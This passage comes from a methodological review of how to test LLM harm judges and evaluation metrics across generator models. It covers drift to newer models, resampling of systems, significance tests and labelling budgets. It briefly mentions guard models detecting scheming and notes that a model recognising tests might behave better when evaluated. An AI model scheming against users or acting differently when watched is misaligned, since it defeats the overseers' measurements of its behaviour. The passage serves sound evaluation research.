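Leaving out a family tests a judge on an unfamiliar developer's models, but these are usually about as old as the models in the labelled set. The next model on a leaderboard will also be newer than all the labelled models, and probably more capable. A benchmark with a fixed labelling budget therefore has to choose between covering more of the existing models and covering the latest ones. Experiments so far mostly favour the latest ones, but they deal more with maths problems, exam scores and images than with harm.

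Many of these experiments also vary the labels used to train a judge rather than those used to test it. The two are related, because if a judge does worse on unfamiliar models, testing it only on familiar ones will overstate its accuracy. But a judge can learn all it needs from the outputs of a few models and still be more accurate on some models than on others. A tester needs to know about that variation, and good training results don't reveal it.

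### Holding out a generator

*Grounding Probes* (2026) provides the closest direct test for faithfulness. It uses a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to find unsupported statements in the RAGTruth responses. The study trained the probe with and without responses from each of the dataset's six generators and kept the test documents out of training. Leaving out a generator lowered the probe's score on that generator's responses by only 0.003 on average, with changes for individual generators ranging from −0.018 to +0.013.

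Training on five generators therefore worked about as well as training on all six. However, five of the six have a close relative in the set, so only the test without Mistral removed a whole model family. Even when the probe trained on all six generators, its score ranged from 0.858 to 0.934 across them.

Adding a second model to the training data can help more when the judge has trained on only one. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a judge to tell successful runs by AI agents from failed ones. On a model outside its training data, the judge's chance of ranking a successful run above a failed one was 0.795 after training on one model and 0.835 after training on two. The chance was about 0.86 for models it had trained on, so the second model closed more than half of the gap. The paper attributes the gain to the variety of models because the tasks stayed the same, but the second model's runs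 may also have enlarged the training set. Adding models didn't help on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the judge did no better than an untrained version.

Several studies found that training on text from one model can be enough for a detector to work on others. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one of five models also worked well on text from the others. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector on GPT-4o-mini's maths solutions. It carried over to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but less well to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

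*HalluPeer* (2026) had Qwen3-32B insert errors into scientific peer reviews and trained detectors to find them. When Mistral and Llama models inserted the errors instead, the detectors' F1 scores mostly changed by less than 0.05. All three models followed the same instructions, which probably made their errors more alike than natural errors would be. One detector found all 20 genuine errors in a separate set of 1,161 human reviews, but it wrongly flagged 22% of the other reviews.

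But the choice of generator can matter a great deal. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) trained each detector on false statements that one model had written for a set of dialogues. On one set, the detector for Llama 2 13B had an F1 score of 0.977 on that model's statements but averaged 0.651 on other models'. The detector for Mixtral-Large scored 0.891 on its own model's statements and averaged 0.881 on others'. On all three sets of dialogues, among the Llama and Mixtral detectors, the one that scored highest on its own generator had the lowest average on the others.

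Nobody seems to have varied the number of generators for a harm judge. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) instead added new kinds of misbehaviour to the training data for guard models, which are judges that watch for unsafe behaviour. This reliably helped guard models detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users, but for some other kinds of misbehaviour it made no difference or made detection worse.

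*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) kept the judges fixed and compared eight generators. It measured how often a judge changed its verdict on a response when the prompt also included retrieved documents. Responses from Gemma 7B caused the fewest changes with Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most with GPT-oss-20B. A generator that is easy for one judge may therefore be hard for another, so a benchmark built from a few difficult generators may not challenge every judge.

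### Thousands of image generators

Detectors of AI-generated images must also work on images from new models, and researchers in that field can sample far more generators. For *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) collected 2.7 million images from 4,803 models and trained detectors to tell them from real images. In one experiment, they held the training set at 100,000 images and varied the number of models it drew on from three to 3,333, with ten random groups of models for each number. Detection of images from unseen models improved steadily as the number of models grew and began to level off only beyond about 1,000.

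That is about 100 times the number of systems at which, as described earlier, prediction intervals for a judge's accuracy stop narrowing much. Training needs more generators than testing because a detector has to learn the traces that generators leave in their images, and each new generator may leave different ones. Testing only involves estimating how much a finished detector's accuracy varies from one generator to the next.

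The models in this experiment were also closely related. All used a technique called latent diffusion, and many were adaptations of one model, Stable Diffusion. Park and Owens compared 4,763 of these models with 19 models of various types they picked by hand. Detectors trained on either group did about equally well on images from commercial models, although the hand-picked group supplied fewer than half as many images. A detector trained on both groups did better than either.

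In another comparison, images from 1,000 random models always beat the same number of images from ten popular ones. The advantage was larger for accuracy, which depends on a cut-off, than for a measure that doesn't use one. Park and Owens suggest that a varied set of generators may be especially important for setting the cut-off. This could matter for judges too, since a change in style mainly makes some of them flag more or less readily.

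Results for other datasets suggest that a large number of generators isn't enough. A detector trained on RED140, which has images from 140 generators, correctly classified only 56% of the images in the main test, barely better than guessing. A detector trained on GenImage correctly classified 82%. GenImage covers only eight generators, but they include Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which are closer to the models in the test. GenImage also has ten times as many images as RED140, and its detector had a different design, so the choice of generators may not be the main reason for the better result.

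Image detectors are an imperfect analogy for harm judges. An image detector relies on traces of the kind of program that made an image, including details of resizing and compression. A harm judge should ignore such traces and respond only to content, so it may need examples from far fewer generators. Researchers also know which images they generated, so image labels are certain and take no extra work, while harm labels require people, who sometimes disagree.

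### The shelf life of a trained judge

The most careful comparison of older and newer generators concerns the correctness of reasoning. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers per question from each of nine models, using two sets of questions with known answers: DeepScaleR, which contains olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. On DeepScaleR, the weaker group of models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) was right 17% to 26% of the time, and the stronger group (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B) 42% to 50%.

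Each test item paired one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model. The judge had to pick the correct answer when the pair was shown in both orders. A judge guessing at random would do this a quarter of the time. Both groups of generators answered the same questions.

Singh and colleagues built their judges from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, using three training recipes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations that led to correct verdicts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer those explanations over ones that led to incorrect verdicts. The third recipe combines the two. Each judge trained on outputs from three generators in one group, excluding the model it was built from, so the number of generators stayed the same while their strength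 varied.

The table shows the percentage of DeepScaleR items on which each judge was right in both orders. None of the questions had appeared in training.

| Judge | Recipe | Trained on weaker models, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker models, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger models, tested on weaker | Trained on stronger models, tested on stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
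| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | SFT and DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| | SFT and DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | SFT and DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weaker models did worse on stronger ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on stronger models instead raised accuracy on those models by 0.3 to 7.6 points. (According to the paper's text, the largest gain was for Mistral Small 24B with DPO, but in its raw scores the largest gain was for Ministral 8B with the combined recipe.) Each score has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest changes could be noise, but every judge changed in the same direction in each comparison.

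However, the drop seems to come mainly from stronger models' answers being harder to judge, rather than from outdated training. Without any training, the three judges still did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models. Their average loss was 3.5 points, almost the same as the trained judges' 3.6. The stronger models' answers may be harder to judge because their mistakes are subtler.

The gains from retraining are better evidence that newer labels help. On average, replacing weaker models' answers with stronger models' answers in the training data raised accuracy by 4.1 points on stronger models and lowered it by 1.1 points on weaker ones. If the stronger models' answers had been better training data for all models, accuracy should have risen on both.

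The results for untrained judges are the most relevant to testing a judge, because many benchmarks prompt an existing model to do the judging. A test on the weaker models would have overstated an untrained judge's accuracy on the stronger ones by about three to five points. The ranking of judges carried over better than their scores. Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B give eight judges in total, including the untrained versions and those trained on weaker models. Only two of the 28 pairs of judges changed order between the weaker and stronger models, and the judges in each of those pairs differed only in their training recipe. But the eight judges' scores on the weaker models ranged from 34% to 71%, and a ranking is easy to preserve when scores are so far apart.

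The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. The six trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points when judging stronger models, and gained 1.3 to 4.4 points from training on stronger models. Singh and colleagues suggest that the shift matters less for knowledge questions than for difficult maths. It may affect harm judgements differently from either.

Singh and colleagues also tried giving DPO judges already trained on weaker models a shorter round of training on stronger ones. On DeepScaleR, this raised accuracy on stronger models by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral Small, but not at all for Ministral. Training on the stronger models from the start raised it by 7.0, 4.4 and 4.3 points, respectively. The gap between accuracy on weaker and stronger models shrank for all three judges, but for Ministral and Mistral Small this was mostly because they got worse at judging weaker models.

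New questions reduced trained judges' accuracy more than new models did. Judges trained on weaker models were on average 4.6 points less accurate on new DeepScaleR questions than on new answers to questions from their training. For untrained judges, the difference was less than one point, so the new questions weren't much harder in themselves. A labelled set that includes recent models but reuses questions the judge trained on may therefore still overstate the judge's accuracy.

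The study can't separate the effects of strength and age, because the stronger models were mostly also newer and larger. Each weaker model also had a related model in the stronger group, so the results show what happens when familiar developers release better models. A model from an unfamiliar developer might be harder to judge.

### Predicting the next model's scores

Researchers who predict benchmark scores face a similar problem when a new model is better than all earlier ones. To save money, they run the new model on a few questions and use older models' complete results to estimate its overall score. This method also relies on the new model resembling the old ones, although it doesn't involve a judge.

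*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. One test chose the new models at random. Another used the best 30% as the new models and the worst half as the old ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the methods when each new model answered 50 questions.

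| Method | New models chosen at random | New models better than all old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the new model's answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression trained on old models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Old models' results, corrected with the new model's answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

When the new models were a random selection, using older models' results reduced the error considerably. When the new models were better than the old ones, the regression that used those results had almost three times the error of a plain average that ignored them. Raising the number of questions to 200 cut the plain average's error to 2.0 points but left the regression's at 11.1. A shortage of old models can't explain this failure, because every benchmark had more than 40.

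The method in the last row is closely related to prediction-powered inference. It remained slightly better than the plain average because it checks the old models' predictions against the new model's own results.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, come closest to answering whether newer models are more useful than the same number of older ones. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and divided the models into thirds by release date. They then used three scores from each of the newest models to predict its remaining scores. The predictions were significantly better when their method was trained on the middle third than on the oldest third.

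In another experiment, they predicted the scores of 27 recent models, each time using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. They conclude that a few results from the new model improve predictions more than additional older models do.

However, the error falls partly because each revealed score counts as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 30 public scores and the method receives ten of them, a third of the errors are zero. The median over all 30 is then roughly the lower quartile of the errors on the 20 scores that the method actually predicted. The reported medians also differ only in the number of revealed scores, so they don't measure how much additional older models would have helped.

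Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, varied the number of other models and the number of answers from the new model on tasks from the HELM leaderboard. When the new model had answered none of a task's questions, increasing the number of other models from ten to 93 reduced the average error from 12.0 to 10.0 points. In a separate test, increasing the new model's own answers from one to eight per task reduced the error from 12.6 to 7.3. The pattern was similar but weaker on a second collection of benchmarks. The two tests were set up differently, so the comparison is rough, but after the first ten models, a handful of answers from the new one seems to reduce the error more than dozens of additional models.

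### Why the next model may not be another draw

The earlier counts of 19 and 59 systems assume that the next system is exchangeable with those in the sample. A more capable model might not be, even if the sample represents existing models perfectly.

One reason is that models differ in writing style. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of models that score answers, notes that Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer responses. It cites work in which one type of scorer lost up to 7% of its accuracy on answers from a different model. If a new training method changes how most frontier models write, sampling more of the older models will not capture the new style.

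Errors may also become subtler as models improve, as they probably did with the newest summarizers in AggreFact. Harmful outputs could also become subtler if developers prevent blatant compliance but not partial or disguised help.

The judges in the study by Singh and colleagues received the intermediate reasoning steps as well as the final answer. Some models reason at length but show only their conclusions, which leaves less evidence for a judge that depends on those steps to find a mistake. This may matter little if the final answer itself contains harmful instructions, but it matters much more if the judge has to decide whether a model has explained its reasoning honestly.

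A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better during the test. The labelled set would then contain fewer harmful outputs than ordinary use produces, and possibly different kinds. Sensitivity measured on the test outputs might not apply to outputs from ordinary use. Adding models wouldn't reveal the problem if they all recognized the same prompts as a test.

Changes like these can make a judge's average accuracy drift from one generation of models to the next. Suppose accuracy varies between systems of the same generation with a standard deviation, τ, of six percentage points, and that the average falls by d points per generation. If a researcher uses the average over K systems from g generations ago to predict the judge's accuracy on one new system, the typical error is

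√[(g × d)² + τ²/K + τ²].

The first term is the drift, and the other two are the same as in the earlier prediction intervals. The table gives the result in percentage points, ignoring label noise.

| Labelled systems | No drift | Drift of 1 point | Drift of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from the last generation | 6.6 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 40 from the last generation | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 5 from two generations ago | 6.6 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
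| 40 from two generations ago | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

If a judge's accuracy falls by three points per generation, labels from five recent systems predict its accuracy on the next model better than labels from 40 older ones. The 40 older systems are slightly better if the fall is one point, and the two choices are equally good at about 1.4 points. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, untrained judges lost an average of 3.5 points between the weaker and stronger groups on DeepScaleR, but only about 1.4 on MMLU-Pro. If those groups are roughly one generation apart, using newer systems would matter more than using more of them for hard maths, and the two would matter about equally for the exam questions. Nobody has measured how much accuracy falls per generation for harm judges.

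Drift also weakens guarantees based on the worst system in the sample. If the judge's average accuracy has fallen by six points since researchers labelled 19 systems, and accuracies follow a normal distribution, the chance that the next system is harder for the judge than all 19 rises from 5% to about 23%. Researchers could not detect the drop from the spread among those 19 systems, because they all predate it.

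### Judges improve too

Labels from the newest models may not always carry over better, because a judge can stay reliable while the model it judges changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge to train Qwen3-1.7B to answer questions, so the model's answers changed throughout the experiment. The judge's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about seven percentage points on these answers, none of which were available when it was calibrated. A more conventional judge built on the same model was off by 14 points. But this was one small model changing gradually, which is a much easier test than a new frontier model.

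Labels from newer models also seem to remain useful for older ones. In the DeepScaleR results, judges trained on stronger models were tested on weaker ones. Their scores ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above those of judges trained on the weaker models themselves. On MMLU-Pro, the judges trained on stronger models mostly did slightly better. A developer who can train a judge on only one generation of models therefore loses little by choosing the latest.

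A better judge can more than make up for old training data. Mistral Small 24B, after training only on weaker models, judged the stronger ones more accurately than Ministral 8B did after training on the stronger models. It led by 2.7 to 6.2 points across all three recipes. If judges improve as quickly as the models they score, the accuracy of the best available judge might not fall.

But anyone who replaces a benchmark's judge also has to test the new one. Testing it on the existing labelled outputs requires no new labelling, although these outputs come from older models, whose errors a more capable judge may catch easily. The new judge could then score close to 100% on the old set and still miss the next model's subtler errors. Better judges therefore increase the need for fresh labels for testing, even where they reduce it for training.

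## How should a judge's test be designed, analysed and reported?

Collecting new labels for recent models' outputs is expensive, so researchers should first decide which claim the test has to support. If the claim is about new models, the error bars must account for how much the results would vary with a different choice of systems, and the budget must go to sampling more systems rather than collecting thousands of labels from a few.

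### Redrawing systems as well as inputs

A bootstrap test of a summarization metric can resample the articles, the systems that summarized them, or both. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) explains what each choice means.

Suppose 16 systems have each summarized the same 100 articles. Resampling only the articles gives a range for the metric's correlation with human scores if the same 16 systems had summarized other articles. Resampling only the systems gives a range for other systems on the same articles. To resample both, a researcher draws 16 systems and 100 articles with replacement, takes the scores for those systems' summaries of those articles, and calculates the correlation. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations form the interval. Only resampling both covers new systems on new articles,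 which is how people normally use a metric.

Deutsch and colleagues tested the three methods on three labelled datasets. They split each dataset's systems and articles into random halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table shows how often the interval contained that correlation in 1,000 repetitions for QAEval, a question-answering metric.

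| Redrawn | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16 systems) | REALSumm (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Even a perfect 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the correlation in the other half only about 83% of the time, because that second correlation has its own sampling error. The 95% that Deutsch and colleagues treat as ideal is therefore too strict. Judged against 83%, the intervals from redrawing systems alone were nearly wide enough, those from redrawing both systems and articles were sometimes too wide, and those from redrawing articles alone were much too narrow. If the errors are roughly normal, the figures imply that redrawing both makes an interval 1.7 to 2.2 times as wide as redrawing articles alone.

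Intervals that allow for both can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, a standard metric that counts word pairs shared with a human-written summary, the interval for Kendall's τ on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84. The metric might therefore misorder anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs. On TAC 2008, which has far more systems, the interval ran from 0.49 to 0.74.

Running the metric on more outputs from each system does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling few systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, scored each system on all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 with human labels. Confidence intervals from resampling articles became 51% narrower on SummEval and 16% narrower on REALSumm, but those from resampling systems narrowed by only 1% and 6%.

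For a harm judge, researchers should likewise redraw the prompts as well as the systems, and redraw whole families if some systems are related.

### What a test with few systems can show

A researcher can compare two judges by calculating the difference in their accuracy on each system. If neither judge is really better, each difference is equally likely to favour either one. The researcher can therefore flip the signs of the differences in every possible combination and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

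With five systems, there are only 2⁵ = 32 combinations of which judge wins on each system. Even if judge A beats judge B on all five, the opposite result would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/32, or 0.0625. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the differences are and however many outputs people labelled. With six systems, the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, but judge A has to win on all six to reach it. With ten, the lowest is 0.002, and a test that counts only wins would still give 0.02 if judge A lost on one system.

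Comparing several judges takes more systems than comparing two. Seven judges form 21 pairs. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, a standard correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/21, or 0.0024, for each pair. No pair can meet that threshold with fewer than ten systems.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend a different test, which swaps two metrics' scores one summary at a time. In their simulation, it most often detected that a deliberately damaged version of ROUGE was worse than the original. But the simulation didn't measure how often the test found a difference where none existed. Swapping single outputs ignores the resemblance between outputs from the same system, so if judge A is better on some systems and judge B on others, the test could make a chance advantage look significant. Swapping all of a system's scores together, which amounts to the sign-flip test above, is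 safer for a claim about new systems.

Correlations across a few systems are just as imprecise. The usual way to compute a 95% interval for a correlation r across K systems is the Fisher transformation, which converts r to arctanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(K − 3), and converts the results back. For a correlation of 0.8, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95 with ten systems and from 0.62 to 0.90 with thirty. Adding labels per system doesn't narrow the interval for a given correlation, because the formula uses only r and K. The formula assumes normally distributed scores, but Deutsch and colleagues found that summarization data often violate this assumption.

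### The advice to use ten models

Researchers sometimes cite a rule that such comparisons need at least ten models. The rule comes from *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (2024), in which Perlitz, Gera and colleagues studied whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. They drew random groups of models and calculated Kendall's τ between pairs of benchmarks for each group. The standard deviation of τ approached 0.25 for the smallest groups and fell gradually as the groups grew. Between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models chosen.

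Perlitz and colleagues recommend "at least 10 models, preferably more", picked at random from the full range of sizes and designs. Following this advice reduced the standard deviation in their data from 0.31 to 0.20. The variation falls smoothly as models are added, so ten is a practical choice rather than a threshold. Larger groups drawn from one pool also share more models, which makes their results look more stable than they would be for entirely new models.

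The advice wasn't meant for tests of judges. Perlitz and colleagues consider it practical because most benchmarks already have scores for more than ten models. Each system added to a judge's test, however, needs human labels. Ten is still a sensible minimum for such a test, because prediction intervals for a new system narrow quickly as systems are added, up to about ten.

It isn't enough for every purpose, though. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) cite the rule and use fifteen models to compare nine tests of persuasiveness. They put the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so a single correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. They also repeat their main analysis with each model left out in turn, which is an easy way to check whether a result depends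 on one unusual system.

### Disagreement that more questions can't remove

The estimates by Anand of how much judges disagree about particular systems, described earlier, come from generalizability theory. This method treats each of the nine judges' roughly 350,000 scores as a sum of parts:

score = average + system + question + judge + system-by-question + system-by-judge + question-by-judge + remainder.

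A judge who is equally harsh on everyone doesn't change the ranking of systems, and neither does a question that is hard for everyone. Only the parts that involve a particular system matter. If q questions and j judges score every system once, and σ² stands for the variance of each part,

error variance = σ²(system-by-question)/q + σ²(system-by-judge)/j + σ²(remainder)/(qj).

More questions shrink only the first and last terms. With a single judge, the reliability of the ranking therefore has a ceiling:

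ceiling = σ²(system) ÷ [σ²(system) + σ²(system-by-judge)].

For each of four question sets, the table gives this ceiling and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions. The set of six current judges leaves out a deliberately weak model, an older one and a duplicate of another judge.

| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, all nine | Judges needed, six current |
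|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 2 | 1 |
| Chosen to separate systems | 0.75 | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |

The ceiling always exists, but its height depends heavily on which judges a researcher would accept. It is also hard to measure with only 42 systems, and the 95% interval for MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling ran from 0.46 to 0.72. Estimates are much less precise with fewer systems. In Kishore's simulated example, the variance in severity between three models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

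In Anand's comparisons with GPT-4o-mini's answers, pairwise scoring raised the ceiling to 0.986, with an interval of 0.934 to 1.000, though only 11 systems had complete data. Anand concludes that scoring answers one at a time causes the low ceilings. The choice of judges may explain part of the difference, since six current judges reached 0.93 on one set of questions without pairwise scoring. For harm, pairwise comparisons can show which of two answers is worse, but not what share of a model's answers is harmful.

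Highly reliable judges can still be wrong. On SummEval, going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation τ between the judges' ranking and the experts' only rose from 0.60 to 0.71. A judge's test should therefore apply the same analysis to the judge's errors, measured against human labels. The part of those errors that varies by system has variance τ², and adding prompts doesn't reduce it either.

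In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated the safety of 141 responses by four models to prompts from *AILuminate*. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and judges' disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The analysis used no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. As Messing acknowledges, it also leaves out judges' disagreement about particular systems, which is the most important thing to measure in a test for new models.

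Researchers also have to decide what counts as a system. When Anand ranked the 14 underlying models instead of their 42 configurations, MT-Bench's nine-judge ceiling fell from 0.60 to 0.40. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found an even larger gap in tests of AI agents, which combine a model with software that lets it use tools. Rankings had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and software, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models alone. Unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability for models alone by at most about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from having so few kinds of software. Similarly, a judge's test on twenty configurations of one model would support a claim about configurations, not about other models.

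### Dividing a budget between systems and labels

Adding a system has a fixed cost, such as obtaining access, setting it up and generating its outputs. Call this c, and let a be the cost of one label. A budget B then pays for K = B ÷ (c + an) systems with n labels each. The variance of the judge's average accuracy was (τ² + σ²/n) ÷ K, so it becomes

variance = (τ² + σ²/n) × (c + an) ÷ B.

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on n. One is τ²an, which grows as n increases, and the other is σ²c/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

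labels per system = √((c/a) × (σ²/τ²)).

In the running example, σ² is 0.124 and τ² is 0.0036, a ratio of 34.4. If adding a system costs as much as 20 labels, the formula gives √(20 × 34.4), or about 26 labels per system. This number doesn't depend on the budget, so a researcher with more money should add systems and keep the number of labels per system the same.

The original design, with 500 labels from each of four systems, costs as much as 2,080 labels. The table shows other ways to spend that amount. The margins for a new system use the simple prediction interval described earlier, and all errors are in percentage points.

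| Labels per system | Systems | Standard error of the average | 95% margin for a new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 1.5 | ±25 |
| 26 | 45 | 1.4 | ±19 |
| 50 | 29 | 1.4 | ±16 |
| 100 | 17 | 1.7 | ±15 |
| 200 | 9 | 2.2 | ±16 |
| 500 | 4 | 3.1 | ±22 |

To estimate the average, anything between ten and 50 labels per system is nearly as good as 26. A forecast for a new system needs more, and about 100 labels from each of 17 systems works best, because label noise makes the systems look more different than they are. Subtracting the estimated noise would shrink the forecast's margin at 26 labels per system to around ±12, but the estimate of the between-system variance, τ², would then have a standard error half as large as τ².

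The formula requires a value for τ, which nobody has measured well for harm judges. If τ were 0.03 instead of 0.06, the best number of labels would double to about 53. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variation. A pilot with four or five systems would give only a crude estimate of τ, but the values in the table vary little, which suggests that a crude estimate is good enough.

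### Finding enough harmful outputs

Those 26 labels were for estimating accuracy, which uses every output. Sensitivity is calculated only from harmful outputs, so if 2% of a system's responses are harmful, collecting 26 harmful ones takes about 1,300 responses.

If people had to read all 1,300 responses, finding each harmful output would effectively take 50 labels. The formula would then give a design with many more systems but only about four harmful outputs from each, found among some 190 responses. This would be efficient for estimating average sensitivity, but four outputs are too few to show that a judge fails on one particular system.

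Labelling mainly the outputs that the judge flags doesn't solve the problem, because it causes the verification bias described earlier. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would pass about 1,213 of the 1,300 responses. Only about three of those would be harmful, so a random sample of 100 passed responses would usually include none of them. Researchers can use a second judge of a different kind to search for missed harmful responses, as long as they record each output's chance of being selected for labelling and reweight the results.

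Harder prompts are another option. If jailbreaks raised the share of harmful outputs to 30%, 87 responses would be enough. But harmful responses to jailbreaks may look different from those that ordinary users receive, so the test should include some of both and report them separately.

### A worked design

Suppose a benchmark's maintainers want to use a harm judge on chat models released over the next year. They define a system as a model with its default settings, and choose 20. Fourteen, from ten families, came out before a cut-off date. The other six came out later and are from six different families, two of which do not appear in the older group.

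Every system answers the same 100 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. In a small pilot, the full set produced harmful outputs roughly 30% of the time. This gives 2,000 outputs in total and, on average, 30 harmful ones per system. Well-defended systems will produce fewer, so the maintainers generate extra responses from those and label them as a separate sample. Annotators don't see which system produced an output or how any judge rated it.

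Because the prompts are shared, or crossed with the systems, a difference in the judge's accuracy between two systems can't come from one of them having received easier prompts. Crossing also lets the bootstrap redraw systems and prompts separately. But the test still has only 100 prompts, however many systems answer them. If the judge struggles with a topic that the list happens to include, the mistake recurs across all 20 systems and doesn't average out.

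The maintainers use only the 14 older systems to choose a judge, set its cut-off and estimate its error rates, leaving out one family at a time. Some outputs will be missing, for instance because a request timed out. Hardy and colleagues handle such gaps with a Bayesian model that estimates all the variances together, but they warn that it can't replace comparisons that nobody made.

With the variances of the running example and an average accuracy of 85%, the prediction interval for a new system extends down to about 69%. If that is too low, the maintainers can stop and look for a better judge before using the later group.

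Otherwise, the maintainers fix the judge's version, instructions and cut-off, and run it once on the six later systems to check for drift. This check is not very sensitive. The difference between the two groups' average accuracies has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only a drop of seven points or more would stand out clearly. Finding all six systems inside the prediction interval wouldn't prove much either, because that would happen 26% of the time even if the interval really covered only 80% of systems. A clear drop is therefore a reason to distrust the older labels, but the absence of one doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

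When a new model arrives, the maintainers run the judge on all its outputs and have people label a random 300. They combine the judge's verdicts with the human labels using PPI++, which doesn't assume that the judge's error rates carry over. If the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%, the margin of error at a harm rate of 10% would be about ±2.3 points, compared with ±3.4 from the labels alone. At a harm rate of 2%, it would be ±1.4 points, which is large relative to the rate.

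The 300 labels also test the judge. At a harm rate of 10%, they cover about 270 acceptable outputs, enough to measure specificity on the new model to within three points. But they cover only about 30 harmful ones, or six if the harm rate is 2%, so a fall in sensitivity could easily go unnoticed.

The maintainers then add the new model and its date to the labelled set. After a year of regular releases, they might have ten more systems, all newer than the original 20, and could drop the oldest. If they replace the judge, they can run the new judge on every stored output without paying for more labels.

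### What to report

Existing papers leave out much of what a reader would need. Anand examined 227 papers that compare systems using a language model as the judge. About 91% named the judge, but only 46% gave any measure of uncertainty, and 20% stated whether they had repeated the evaluation. A paper that tests a judge should report:

- the name, exact version, developer, release date and settings of every system whose outputs people labelled, and which of the systems are known to be related;
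- the numbers of harmful and acceptable outputs from each system, with the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each;
- how the researchers selected outputs for labelling, and whether any judge's verdicts influenced the selection;
- the average over systems with an interval that allows for a different choice of systems, the spread between systems after subtracting label noise, a prediction interval for a new system, and the result for the worst system;
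- which systems the researchers used to choose or adjust the judge, which ones they kept for the final test, and which models' outputs the judge was trained on;
- the judge's own version and instructions, and the dates on which it ran.

Kishore recommends archiving raw outputs as well, because companies update their models without notice. Other researchers can then use the outputs and the generators' names to redo the analysis for any group of systems.

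If people will use a judge to rank models, the paper should also report how well the judge orders models of similar quality. In the later study by Deutsch and colleagues, the metric BERTScore had a τ of 0.77 over all pairs of systems in SummEval, but only 0.42 over the fifth of pairs whose scores were closest.

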